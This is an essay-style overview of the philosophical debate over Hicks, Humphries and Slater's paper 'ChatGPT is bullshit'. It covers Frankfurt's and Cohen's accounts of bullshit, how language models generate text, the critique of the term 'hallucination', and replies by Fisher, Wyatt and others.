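# "ChatGPT is bullshit": the Frankfurtian analysis of language model output

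## Frankfurt's idea of bullshit and its first uses for chatbots

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, published "ChatGPT is bullshit" in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in June 2024. They argue that ChatGPT and similar chatbots produce text with no regard for whether it is true, and that "bullshit" is therefore a better word for the chatbots' false statements than the usual "hallucination".

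"Bullshit" is a technical term here, taken from the essay "On Bullshit" by Harry Frankfurt (1929–2023), an American philosopher at Princeton. He published it in the literary journal *Raritan* in 1986, and Princeton University Press reissued it as a very short book in 2005. The book has sold more than one million copies, according to Prusak (2025) in *The Ethics of Deception*.

### The liar and the bullshitter

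Frankfurt explains bullshit by comparing it with lying. "ChatGPT is bullshit" adopts the traditional definition of lying, on which to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it is true. Whether someone is lying therefore depends on their state of mind. Someone who passes on a false rumour in good faith is not lying, and neither is a comedian who tells an invented anecdote without wanting anyone to believe it. The statement need not even be false, so a man who says a shop is shut to mislead someone, thinking it is open, has lied even if the shop closed an hour ago.

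A liar needs beliefs about his subject. In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that a good liar needs a fair number of them, because he has to fit his falsehood among the surrounding facts without it being noticed. He pays about as much attention to the truth as an honest man does. A bullshitter chooses his statements to serve some other purpose, regardless of whether they are true. Frankfurt describes a Fourth of July orator, introduced as an example of "humbug", the politer word, who talks grandly about "our great and blessed country" and its divinely guided founders. The orator wants his listeners to think he is a patriot and does not much care what they come to believe about American history.

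Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still a fake because of where it came from. *On Bullshit*, The New Republic's review of the book, comes close to giving a test when it says that the speaker would have said the same thing had the statement been false. The test concerns what guides the statement, not what the speaker knows. An orator might hold correct beliefs about the founders, state them, and still be bullshitting if those beliefs had no part in his choice of words.

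Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lies, because he believed that people who habitually say whatever suits them may stop paying attention to how things are. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, finds this far-fetched, since a successful advertiser has to know a lot about what her audience will believe. That seems right about skilled human bullshitters, but it doesn't address the harm to their listeners.

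### Does a bullshitter have to deceive?

For most of the essay, Frankfurt requires only a lack of concern with truth. He regards "indifference to how things really are" as "of the essence of bullshit", and in a 2002 reply to a critic he again called this its defining feature. A few pages later in the essay, however, he sets a stronger requirement. The bullshitter may not want to deceive us about the facts, but "what he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise". He wants to pass for someone who is trying to tell the truth. As The New Republic observes, this makes him a liar after all, though "at the meta-level".

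What counts as bullshit depends on which of Frankfurt's passages one takes as the definition. Anything that produces statements without regard for their truth could meet the weaker condition, but the stronger one requires a speaker who has intentions and some idea of what the audience thinks he is doing.

Frankfurt's own examples differ on whether bullshit requires deception. The best known concerns Fania Pascal, who knew the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. She had just had her tonsils out, and told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt points out that Pascal was not lying, because she did feel bad. Her fault, in Wittgenstein's eyes, was that she described her feeling without even trying to get it right. Nothing in the story suggests that she hoped to mislead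 him about what she was doing, so if her remark is bullshit, bullshit does not require deception. Hicks, Humphries and Slater rely on this case. It is a little weaker than they suggest, because Frankfurt says that the remark is bullshit to the Wittgenstein of the anecdote, whose reaction he calls "absurdly intolerant". But Frankfurt draws his sentence about the essence of bullshit directly from this example, and he presents that sentence as his own view.

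Advertising is a harder case for the stronger condition, which requires the speaker to deceive people about their enterprise. Frankfurt counts advertising, along with public relations and politics, among the "classic paradigms" of bullshit. Advertisers use market research, polling and psychological tests to get every word right, but it is hard to see whom they deceive about their enterprise, since everyone knows that an advertisement is there to sell something. In his 2002 reply, Frankfurt discussed the Marlboro campaign, which suggested that smokers are as brave as cowboys. Probably few viewers thought the company was sincerely reporting on the courage of smokers.

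Frankfurt contrasts bullshit with the "bull session", in which friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex without committing themselves to them. The friends may be as unconcerned with truth as any advertiser, but Frankfurt says their talk differs from bullshit because nobody pretends to mean what they say. If indifference to truth were enough for bullshit, he would have no grounds for excluding the bull session. One way to reconcile the passages, though Frankfurt never puts it this way, is to require only that the speech be of a kind that normally aims at truth, whatever the speaker intends. Pascal's remark would then count as bullshit, since Wittgenstein heard it as a description of fact, and the bull session would not.

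Soon after the book appeared, philosophers began to ask whether bullshit requires deceptive intent, as Kotzee did in *Our Vision and our Mission*. Twenty years on, Reitsma concludes that no single account can fit everything in the essay. He would keep deception as a requirement and drop indifference to truth. Suppose three colleagues make a television commercial which hints that a slimming pill has passed scientific tests. Ed and Winnie know that it hasn't, while Edwina has never thought about it. If indifference to truth is the essence of bullshit, only Edwina is bullshitting, which Reitsma thinks is plainly wrong. "ChatGPT is bullshit" takes the opposite approach. It keeps indifference as the requirement and makes deception optional, calling bullshit "hard" when it involves deception and "soft" when it doesn't.

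### Cohen looks at the text instead

In 2002 Frankfurt replied to a critic, G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford. Cohen's *Deeper into Bullshit* starts from two dictionary senses of the noun: "nonsense, rubbish", and trivial or insincere talk. Frankfurt had analysed something like the second sense, in which bullshit is whatever bullshitting produces. Cohen was interested in the first, in which the fault lies in the words themselves, whatever the speaker's state of mind. In this sense, a disciple who sincerely repeats her master's empty sentences is uttering bullshit, while someone who doesn't care about the truth but happens to say something true is not.

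Cohen is mainly concerned with bullshit in academic writing, especially a kind he calls "unclarifiable unclarity". A text has this fault if it is obscure and any clear version would no longer be recognizable as a version of what it said. He offers one sufficient sign of it, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. If adding or removing a "not" leaves a sentence just as plausible to a reader, the reader had not grasped anything in it. Cohen also counts as bullshit arguments with gross faults of logic or evidence, and speculation that nobody could ever check, such as the remark that people spend much more time thinking about sex than they did a hundred years ago.

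He had a practical reason for looking at the product. Critics can see a text but not the process behind it, so if they attack the writer's motives, they may falsely accuse someone honest.

Frankfurt agreed with Cohen that his own account covers only one kind of bullshit, and that Cohen's kind deserves the name too. He objected to some of the details in a reply that now serves as a postscript to the anniversary edition. Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), an essay on that edition, sets out his objections. Cohen declines to define clarity, which leaves it uncertain what counts as unclarifiable and how much of it a text must contain. A book that looks hopeless today may also simply be original, and later scholarship may make sense of it. These are fair objections to unclarity as a criterion, but they weaken the rest of Cohen's list much less, since a reader can often show that an argument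 is illogical without any theory of clarity.

Philosophers now distinguish process-based accounts of bullshit, like Frankfurt's, from output-based accounts, like Cohen's, and some defend the second kind in the debate about chatbots. An answer can be bullshit on either account without being bullshit on the other. For example, a process with no regard for truth might produce an excellent paragraph. Anyone who calls a chatbot's answer bullshit could be criticizing the process or the output, and evidence for one criticism is not evidence for the other.

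### How a chatbot writes, and what "hallucination" means

A large language model, the program inside a chatbot, is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet (strictly, the next "token", which is a word or a piece of one). At each point the model estimates how likely each possible next word is, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next word a higher probability. To write, the trained model calculates these probabilities, picks a word at random with likelier words favoured, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely word. To turn this program, which continues documents, into an assistant, companies train it further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people rate or compare answers.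 Companies train a second model to predict these judgments, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Neither stage scores truth directly, so training favours true sentences to the extent that people write them more often than false ones and rate them more highly.

A model built in this way will usually be right about the capital of France, but it may be wrong about something more obscure in the same even tone. When Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT in 2023 for evidence on a biological subject, it gave five references. None of the titles existed, and the database numbers attached to them belonged to unrelated papers. Engineers and journalists call this hallucination. Wyatt's *Output first*, a set of lecture slides on the debate, quotes OpenAI's 2025 definition of hallucinations as cases "where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true". The term has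 critics, partly because it ordinarily means perceiving something that is not there, and a model that only continues text perceives nothing.

### The label before 2024, and the paper's reception

Frankfurt wrote in 1986 that people cannot avoid bullshit when they have to talk about things they know nothing about. ChatGPT gives a fluent answer to nearly any question, and writers applied Frankfurt's idea to it within days of its release at the end of November 2022. On 6 December, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a post titled "ChatGPT is a bullshit generator. But it can still be amazingly useful". They defined bullshit as speech that aims to persuade without regard for the truth, and noted that language models learn to produce plausible text but have no source of truth during training.

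Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School called ChatGPT "a consummate bullshitter" in *ChatGPT Is a Tipping Point for AI*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* the same month. He said he meant this in a technical sense, but he defined the term as "convincing-sounding nonsense, devoid of truth". That definition describes the text, so it is closer to Cohen's than to Frankfurt's. As an example, he wrote that the chatbot will make up facts when asked to explain how we know that dinosaurs had a civilisation. Within a month of the launch, people were using both senses of the word without distinguishing them.

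Wyatt lists several others who "argued (or simply claimed)" the same thing before 2024, including Gary Marcus in 2022 and Bergstrom and Ogbunu in 2023. He still credits the Glasgow paper with setting off the philosophical debate.

Times Higher Education reported that people had read "ChatGPT is bullshit" more than 400,000 times within weeks, an unusually high number for an article in a philosophy journal. Hicks told the magazine he hoped that calling chatbot output "bullshit" might discourage students from using chatbots to write their essays. He said marks in the first two years of the degree had recently fallen, with Cs and Ds much more common than before, and he thought AI was the most likely cause.

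Some early readers were less impressed. In the comments on *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a June 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one reader asked whether this was "supposed to be a new insight", since people had been calling ChatGPT a Frankfurtian bullshit engine from the start. Another objected that bullshitters have motives and language models have none. A third thought the deception happened in the reader, who takes the output for something it is not. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the post, compromised by calling the output "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy".

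## The argument of Hicks, Humphries and Slater

One reader on Language Log objected that language models, unlike bullshitters, have no motives. But Hicks, Humphries and Slater had already defined bullshit so that it doesn't require a motive. They wrote about ChatGPT as it was in 2023 and early 2024, when GPT-4 was its best-known model, and thought the same argument applied to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA.

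### Soft and hard bullshit

The Glasgow philosophers keep both readings of Frankfurt's essay, the one that requires deception and the one that doesn't, by treating bullshit as a genus with several species. They give three definitions:

- Bullshit in general is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
- Hard bullshit is bullshit that a speaker produces with the intention of misleading the audience about what he or she is up to.
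- Soft bullshit is bullshit that a speaker produces without that intention.

A student who hasn't done the reading but talks confidently in class is a hard bullshitter. He may not want to mislead anyone about the subject, but he wants to pass for someone who knows it. In a short recorded talk, *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries adds the example of politicians who praise their great country when all they want is power. Someone who chatters for its own sake, without regard for whether it is true, produces soft bullshit.

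Frankfurt accepted, in his reply to Cohen, that there is more than one kind of bullshit, and cases like Pascal's remark and the Marlboro advertisements seem to fit only the wider definition. But Hicks, Humphries and Slater adopt it mainly because of the harm that bullshit does. Frankfurt thought indifference to truth dangerous because civilized life depends on people respecting the difference between true and false. Idle chatter can weaken that respect even if the speaker hides nothing. The general category is also useful in practice, because a listener can often tell that a speaker doesn't care about the truth without knowing whether he means to mislead anyone.

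Under these definitions, nothing can be both soft and hard bullshit, because soft bullshit lacks the intention that hard bullshit requires. Yet Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that ChatGPT is "at minimum" a soft bullshitter and may be a hard one. This makes sense if "soft bullshit" sometimes means bullshit of any kind, which is how Humphries uses it when he describes soft bullshit as "simply an utterance produced without regard for the truth". So their firm claim is that ChatGPT produces bullshit in the general sense. Whether that bullshit is soft or hard depends on whether ChatGPT has intentions, and which ones.

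### The argument by cases

The authors say they have "an easy argument by cases" that ChatGPT is a soft bullshitter. With its steps written out, it runs as follows:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they match its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text rather than accurate text.
4. So even if it has intentions, it does not intend to convey truths.
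5. Anything that makes statements without intending to convey truths is indifferent to whether they are true.
6. ChatGPT is therefore indifferent to the truth of what it writes, and what it writes is bullshit.

Lacking the intention to convey truths isn't enough to make a speaker indifferent to them, since a liar also lacks that intention and is far from indifferent. Hicks, Humphries and Slater add that ChatGPT can't care about conveying or hiding the truth because it can't care about anything. That is enough to show indifference if ChatGPT has no intentions. If it does have some, they also need to assume that it aims only to produce convincing text, and so has no more interest in hiding facts than in reporting them.

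The argument depends mostly on the claim about design. Hicks, Humphries and Slater support it by pointing to next-word prediction and quoting Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, who wrote in 2022 that language models "are only manipulating the form of language" and that nobody designed them to express an underlying body of information. The paper doesn't discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A month later, the three restated their argument for a wider audience in the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, where they mention that human trainers later refine the predictions by judging whether the outputs are "sensible speech". Trainers could therefore reward accuracy as well as fluency, so the claim about design is less secure for a finished chatbot than for a model that has only learned to predict text.

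Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that next-word prediction favours true sentences to some extent. If people are right more often than chance, likely continuations of what they have written will also tend to be true. They think this may make a chatbot more accurate than chance, but doesn't give the chatbot any intention to convey truths. Human bullshitters also say many true things, partly because some truth makes bullshit more convincing.

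Hicks, Humphries and Slater agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter, even though a rock can't care about truth either. But ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text, and they note that most people who study the question think its sentences usually mean something. ChatGPT also appears to make assertions and give advice independently of its users and designers. A book can be full of bullshit without being a bullshitter, because somebody else wrote it. In a footnote, they consider the view that chatbot sentences are meaningless because nobody intends to communicate anything by them. Even if that is right, they think, people could still treat the sentences as if they expressed claims, an approach the philosopher Fintan Mallory calls fictionalism about chatbots.

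Their reply adds a condition that the definition doesn't state. To be bullshit, an utterance must at least look like something that could be true or false. Wyatt thinks they must be using "utterance" to mean an assertion. Questions are neither true nor false, so someone who asks one is indifferent to whether it is true, but that doesn't make the question bullshit.

### Why a correct answer still counts

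When someone asks ChatGPT, "What is the capital of France?", the model gives "Paris" nearly all of the probability and outputs it, because the training text contains many sentences that link France, capitals and Paris. The answer is true, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater's definition of bullshit depends on the speaker's attitude towards the truth. On their account, the model produced "Paris" only because it was a likely word in that position. Nothing in the process checked the answer against the world. The argument by cases applies just as it would to a false answer, so "Paris" is bullshit, and it is soft bullshit if ChatGPT has no intention to mislead. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept this result, writing in Scientific American that "it's bullshitting even when it says true things".

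If most of the training text had mistakenly named Lyon as the capital, the model would have answered "Lyon" by the same steps and in the same tone. In this sense its answer depends on the text, whatever the facts are. But what people write usually depends on the facts. If France had moved its capital to Lyon a century ago, people would have written about it, and the model would now be right to answer "Lyon". Hicks, Humphries and Slater allow for this when they say that if ChatGPT tracks truth at all, it does so "indirectly, and incidentally". Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, treats such indirect tracking as a reason to deny that the model is indifferent to truth.

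The definition also covers difficult and useful answers. Wyatt gives the example of uploading a draft article to Claude and getting back a report that identifies real flaws he had missed. The Glasgow definition classes that report as bullshit, just as it does a list of five articles that don't exist.

### The user as the bullshitter

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also call ChatGPT a "bullshit machine", a description that doesn't require the program to have intentions. On this view the bullshitter is the person using it, who doesn't care whether the text is true but wants readers to believe it. Their example is a student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT. If he cared about accuracy, they say, he would not use a program notorious for making up sources. He does care about some features of the text, since a recipe for Bakewell tarts would be no use to him as an essay on the philosophy of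 science.

Frankfurt held that bullshit is still bullshit when someone else repeats it, so long as the person who originated it didn't care whether it was true. When a student has ChatGPT write an essay, it is unclear who originated it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater place ChatGPT somewhere between a pen, which creates nothing unless someone directs it, and a human bullshitter, who can produce bullshit on his own initiative, because the student chooses the topic but the program composes the sentences.

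Hicks, Humphries and Slater also compare ChatGPT to a dictionary. Most teachers have marked essays by students who picked long words from a dictionary or thesaurus to seem sophisticated. Such an essay may be bullshit, but nobody would call the dictionary a bullshit artist. ChatGPT contributes much more than a dictionary does, and its design helps attempts at bullshit succeed. Despite the paper's title, they concede that, strictly speaking, perhaps one should say that ChatGPT "outputs bullshit" and not that it is bullshit.

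This argument applies only to users like the student. A traveller who asks for the capital of France because she wants to know does care whether the answer is true. In another short recording, *Truth, Verification and LLMs*, Slater makes a broader criticism that can also apply to people who care a great deal about the truth. He says that language models do not verify anything against the real world, so if you rely on them heavily for research or essays, you are "failing in your verification duties".

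### Does ChatGPT intend to deceive?

ChatGPT itself is a hard bullshitter only if it intends to mislead people about its agenda. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that it does, in a sense that is "robust, although perhaps not literal". On their account, ChatGPT often has no agenda but presents itself as having one, unlike a politician who hides his real agenda behind a more attractive one. They give two arguments for calling this an intention.

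One argument appeals to function. Many philosophers say that a heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts that did so. Some philosophers of mind use the same idea to explain how a mental state can be directed at something. Hicks, Humphries and Slater compare ChatGPT's training to artificial selection, such as breeding animals for a trait. Training keeps the adjustments that improve the model's imitation of human text, so imitating human speech becomes its function. They argue that if such a function counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to present itself as someone to talk to, which is the sort of intention hard bullshit requires. In *For Media Students and Professionals*, Hicks says more simply that ChatGPT has no mind or goals like ours, but that its programmed task is to converse in a way people cannot distinguish from a human's.

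The argument needs a further assumption, because imitation is not always deception. An actor can imitate a king without misleading the audience. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore need to claim, and do claim, that ChatGPT's function includes getting people to believe they are reading the words of a being with beliefs and intentions. What gives an artefact its function also matters. *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge 2025) distinguishes several philosophical models and argues that they bear on how to understand language models.

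Their other argument uses the "intentional stance", an idea from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone taking this stance predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person playing against a chess program, for instance, will probably do better by assuming that it wants to win than by working through its code. If people understood ChatGPT's workings in detail, they could predict its behaviour from its design. They know that OpenAI designed it to chat, but machine learning produced the details, which remain obscure. The authors think this makes it tempting to describe ChatGPT in terms of intentions.

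Hicks, Humphries and Slater ask which intentions, when attributed to ChatGPT, best predict its behavior. They say that anyone who attributes to it a desire to convey truth will predict badly. Anyone who thinks it hallucinates will try to correct its beliefs and improve its inputs, which they say had met with little success. They expect someone who treats it as a hard bullshitter to be better at recognizing when it will state falsehoods, but they don't test this. It is also unclear why the extra intention to deceive should improve the predictions, since someone who thought ChatGPT merely produced plausible text with no concern for truth would expect the same mistakes.

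Hicks, Humphries and Slater are much less confident that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit than that it produces soft bullshit. They are "quite certain" that it does not intend to convey truths, but say only that it "may be" a hard bullshitter, and they admit that this depends on controversial views about mind and meaning. Hicks describes their argument for hard bullshit as guarded. Humphries sounds more sceptical, saying in the recording that models would be hard bullshitters if they were conscious, or if the "wildest speculations" about them were correct, which he doubts. The paper does not make the question depend on consciousness, which it explicitly sets aside along with autonomy and moral responsibility, so Humphries appears to require more of a hard bullshitter in the recording than in the paper.

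Hicks, Humphries and Slater also have a fallback argument for calling the output hard bullshit. Even if ChatGPT intends nothing, its makers and users have intentions, and they think there is clearly an attempt to deceive readers "somewhere along the line". But their definition refers to the agenda of whoever produces the utterance, so it isn't obvious that it applies if ChatGPT produces the utterance and a student does the deceiving. In the next paragraph they return to the more cautious position that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and hard bullshit given certain assumptions.

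### The case against the other words

Hicks, Humphries and Slater use a definition of lying that requires the liar to believe that what he says is false. They see strong reasons to doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs that it is trying to share, and cite work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann on the obstacles to building a lie detector for language models. They also find nothing in ChatGPT's function that would make it a liar, since a program can imitate human speech without aiming to convince anyone of a particular falsehood.

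Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that "hallucination" is the wrong term because it implies perception. In Scientific American they use the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. His eyesight normally gives him a reliable connection to the world, but here it has gone wrong. ChatGPT has no such connection, and its normal process has not broken down when it states a falsehood. It estimates which words are likely and chooses among them, just as it does when it answers correctly.

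The journalist Benj Edwards proposed the term "confabulation" in Ars Technica in 2023. In psychology, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with something convincing, without intending to deceive. Edwards admitted that the comparison with a human brain was imperfect, but thought the term captured the model's creative gap-filling. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that the word wrongly suggests that the model fills gaps only when it makes a mistake, since it predicts the next token even when it is right. They also think the word implies that ChatGPT is generally trying to give accurate information.

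Hicks, Humphries and Slater's best argument against both "hallucination" and "confabulation" is that the same process produces true and false answers, because this argument doesn't depend on any theory of machine minds. But "bullshit" can't replace either word as a name for ChatGPT's errors, since on their account it applies to the correct answers too. An engineer who wants to count the errors will need another term. They also object that the rival terms make chatbots sound human. This argument is weaker because, as critics soon pointed out, people bullshit too.

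### The harm they expect from "hallucination"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater think the choice of word matters because investors, policymakers and the public mostly learn about chatbots through metaphors. "Hallucination" suggests a system that tries to report what it perceives and sometimes gets it wrong. They believe that this feeds hype among enthusiasts and could cause needless alarm among everyone else. The word also suggests that connecting a model to better sources would fix its errors, but they say that adding databases and search engines had not solved the problem. They also worry that people who regard errors as rare lapses may trust the rest of the output too readily. In their view, speaking as if chatbots make mistakes in pursuit of the truth means accepting bullshit as harmless, which is what Frankfurt warned against.

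In Scientific American they add that words like "hallucination" encourage people to see human qualities in software. This is known as the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot. They cite a Google employee who came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and they compare the effect of such words to the false sense of security that the phrase "self driving" has given some drivers. Hicks advises journalists and public relations staff to be careful with metaphors from people in technology, since these may sell a product better than they explain it.

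All this is plausible, but neither the paper nor the article offers survey or experimental evidence that people who hear "bullshit" understand chatbots better or use them more carefully than people who hear "hallucination". Routledge argues that the rhetoric of bullshit is counterproductive in education.

Finally, Hicks, Humphries and Slater worry about who is blamed for a chatbot's errors. Edwards had warned that talk of hallucination could let companies blame the model for its faulty outputs. In 2023 an American lawyer filed a brief citing mostly cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, described "bogus judicial decisions, with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". Saying that ChatGPT hallucinated the cases suggests that it malfunctioned, when it had worked in its usual way and the lawyer had relied on it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that as chatbots come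 into use in health care, it will be crucial to know who is responsible for such errors.

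## Philosophical objections and possible replies

In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024), the philosopher Sarah Fisher says she thinks Hicks, Humphries and Slater are broadly right to compare chatbots with human bullshitters. But she doubts that a program without a mind can meet even their weaker definition of bullshit.

### Can something without a mind bullshit?

The Glasgow definition requires a speaker who is indifferent to the truth, and Fisher sees problems with both "indifferent" and "speaker". Indifference is ordinarily a state of mind, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater count any lack of concern as indifference, so a program with no attitudes qualifies. One could insist that a bullshitter must actually have an attitude of not caring, but Fisher grants them this point because she thinks the word "speaker" causes more trouble. On the standard view, which she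 traces to the philosopher Paul Grice, people say something only if they have the right kind of intentions. The wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to form the word "hi", but nobody has spoken in either case. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it hasn't said anything that it could be indifferent about.

The argument by cases has a problem if ChatGPT has no intentions. The lack of intentions was supposed to guarantee indifference to the truth, but it also means there is no speaker to be indifferent.

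Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply in advance that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences and looks as if it performs speech acts. Fisher agrees that the sentences are meaningful, since English words have conventional meanings, and one can loosely call those meanings what the model "says". But "ChatGPT is bullshit" criticizes an activity, so its criticism requires someone or something that performs that activity, and looking like a speaker isn't enough.

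The footnote in "ChatGPT is bullshit" on fictionalism, the idea that people can treat chatbot sentences as if they expressed claims, is more promising. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, explain why such a pretence can be useful. A friend who tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there doesn't believe in a hunter in the sky, but the fiction helps you find the right stars. Similarly, a user can treat a chatbot's sentence as if somebody had asserted it, decide whether to believe it, and perhaps learn something. But if ChatGPT only makes assertions within a pretence, it only bullshits within the pretence too. That may be enough for practical advice about trusting chatbots, but it is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

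Magnus and colleagues focus mainly on apologies, for which they think the pretence is no use. Apologizing is something a speaker does, and we learn nothing about the rest of the world by pretending that a chatbot is sorry. When a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon in a story was a man, it blamed "a subconscious bias on my part" and apologized. The statement about bias could be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, but the term doesn't quite fit the apology itself, which is neither true nor false. Magnus and colleagues would either widen the term to cover indifference to whether an apology succeeds, or find a new disparaging word.

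In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, Tigard (2025) also appeals to Frankfurt but thinks recent accounts "jump too quickly" to the conclusion that language models are bullshitting.

### Fisher's substitute

Fisher proposes examining a program's procedure instead of its attitudes. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as answering a fact-seeking prompt with propositional content (content that could be true or false) "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". The program doesn't have to be a speaker or want anything. The restriction to fact-seeking prompts excludes fiction, since a user who asks for a ghost story isn't looking for reliable information. The Glasgow definition has no such restriction, which makes it hard to explain why a ghost story by ChatGPT wouldn't be bullshit.

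In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced five paragraphs about a countryside visit in the summer of 1992, in which foliage hid the edge of the pond and photographers were there when Major emerged soaked and smiling. When she entered the same prompt in November, ChatGPT answered that there was no record of such an incident and that she might be misremembering.

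ChatGPT seemed to Fisher to have begun checking its answers, though she doesn't insist on this explanation. The two answers can't show whether it had, because further training might have made the model more likely to reject odd stories about famous people without looking anything up. In that case the second answer was as unchecked as the first, and by her definition ChatGPT was still bullshitting when it got the facts right.

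Fisher describes several kinds of check that would count as taking some account of truth or falsity. A system could draft an answer, compare it with online sources before the user sees it, and delete or flag whatever doesn't match. It could also pass factual questions to other software. Wolfram|Alpha, for example, can calculate the distance between two cities from their coordinates, and ChatGPT can then put the result into a sentence. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up information in outside sources and uses it in its answer. Fisher doesn't require the sources to be good or the answer to be true. People who repeat an error from a reference book aren't bullshitting, and she treats programs the same way.

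Hicks, Humphries and Slater also discuss the link to Wolfram Alpha, and reach the opposite conclusion. They point out that ChatGPT writes database queries the same way it writes to people, by estimating what suitable text would look like. It may therefore send the wrong query or misinterpret the reply. They add that a model uses the database to make its responses more convincing, without really trying to convey the information.

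The point about queries shows that checks can fail, which Fisher already accepts. The claim about what the model is trying to do is harder to defend. If the distance in ChatGPT's answer changes whenever the distance in the database changes, it isn't clear in what sense ChatGPT is still indifferent to the truth.

Fisher defines bullshitting as producing claims without being constrained by available information that would confirm or refute them. But the training text also constrains a model, which answers "Paris" because so many documents agree. People answer such questions from memory too, and we don't usually call that bullshitting, because they had reasonable grounds for the belief when they formed it. Whether training can do for a model what learning does for a person is partly a factual question about models, but Fisher settles it by definition when she treats all unconstrained next-word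 prediction as bullshitting.

### Is everything a chatbot writes bullshit?

Gunkel and Coghlan, in a 2025 reply that Wyatt summarizes, agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit but deny that they always do. They want to define bullshit by flaws in the output, such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic or "damning shallowness". They think models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call these models wholly indifferent to it. Such models still produce some bullshit, which a definition based on indifference has trouble explaining. Gunkel and Coghlan also object that the comparison with human bullshitters makes models seem too human. A person who doesn't care whether a remark is true is at least capable of caring, and it is highly contentious whether a model is.

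Wyatt thinks people would naturally call ChatGPT's list of five invented articles bullshit, but wouldn't normally say that of Claude's report on his draft. He admits that this doesn't refute all process-based accounts, because a more sophisticated one might also separate good outputs from bad. Fisher's account does distinguish between outputs, but it separates checked answers from unchecked ones, so it could still class Claude's report with the invented list.

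Wyatt develops the output-based approach from an account that the philosopher Florian Cova published in 2024. Cova was interested in bullshit that tracks the truth. In Wyatt's version of one example, Shane, who speaks little French, points to a dish on the menu of a grand restaurant in Nice, and the waiter translates its name as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". He orders it and gets sardines in oil. The name isn't arbitrary, since experienced diners could guess roughly what it meant, but it still seems like bullshit. Cova concludes that something is bullshit because it can be deflated. He defines an assertion as bullshit if it looks like an interesting contribution to some inquiry but would turn out to be much less interesting if a minimally competent person inspected it closely.

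On Wyatt's simpler account, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The invented articles are bullshit because they don't help a person looking for real ones, but Claude's report isn't, since it helps the author improve his draft.

Wyatt's definition seems to count many honest mistakes as bullshit. Suppose a visitor asks a local the way to the station. The local, who has walked there every week for years, gives clear directions, not knowing that the station closed that morning. The visitor's only aim is to catch a train, and the directions don't help, so the definition counts them as bullshit. Most people would call them a mistake. Wyatt could reply that he is classifying the words, not accusing the local. He also lists inaccuracy among the features that make an assertion more likely to be bullshit, so he may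 be prepared to accept the result. But then "bullshit" means little more than "no help", and the word no longer identifies what is especially bad about five invented references.

Cova's longer definition handles the local's directions better. His inspector asks whether an assertion is non-trivial and true, "or at least based on reasonable evidence", and the directions arguably pass. Wyatt dropped that clause when he simplified the account. The sardines are also a problem for Wyatt's version. "Prince of the Seas" suggests that the dish is seafood, which is of some use to a man deciding what to eat, and Wyatt's definition doesn't count an assertion as bullshit if it furthers even one aim.

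The accounts give different results for some simple cases:

| Output | Glasgow definition | Fisher: is the model bullshitting? | Wyatt: is the output bullshit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", produced without a check | Bullshit | Yes | No |
| Five invented references, produced without a check | Bullshit | Yes | Yes |
| A referee report that finds real flaws, produced without a check | Bullshit | Yes, if the request counts as fact-seeking | No |
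| A false answer copied from a bad source | Bullshit | No | Yes, if it is no help at all |

Wyatt also defines bullshitting, as a process that produces bullshit more often than not. A model trained only on medical articles, and trained to answer every question directly, will probably make up a year if asked when Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson, was born. A model trained on early American history, and trained to answer only when it has the information, probably won't. Wyatt concludes that models are bullshitters in some contexts and not in others. This seems sensible, but the "more often than not" threshold is generous, because a model that answered 60 per cent of history questions usefully and invented the rest wouldn't count as bullshitting about history.

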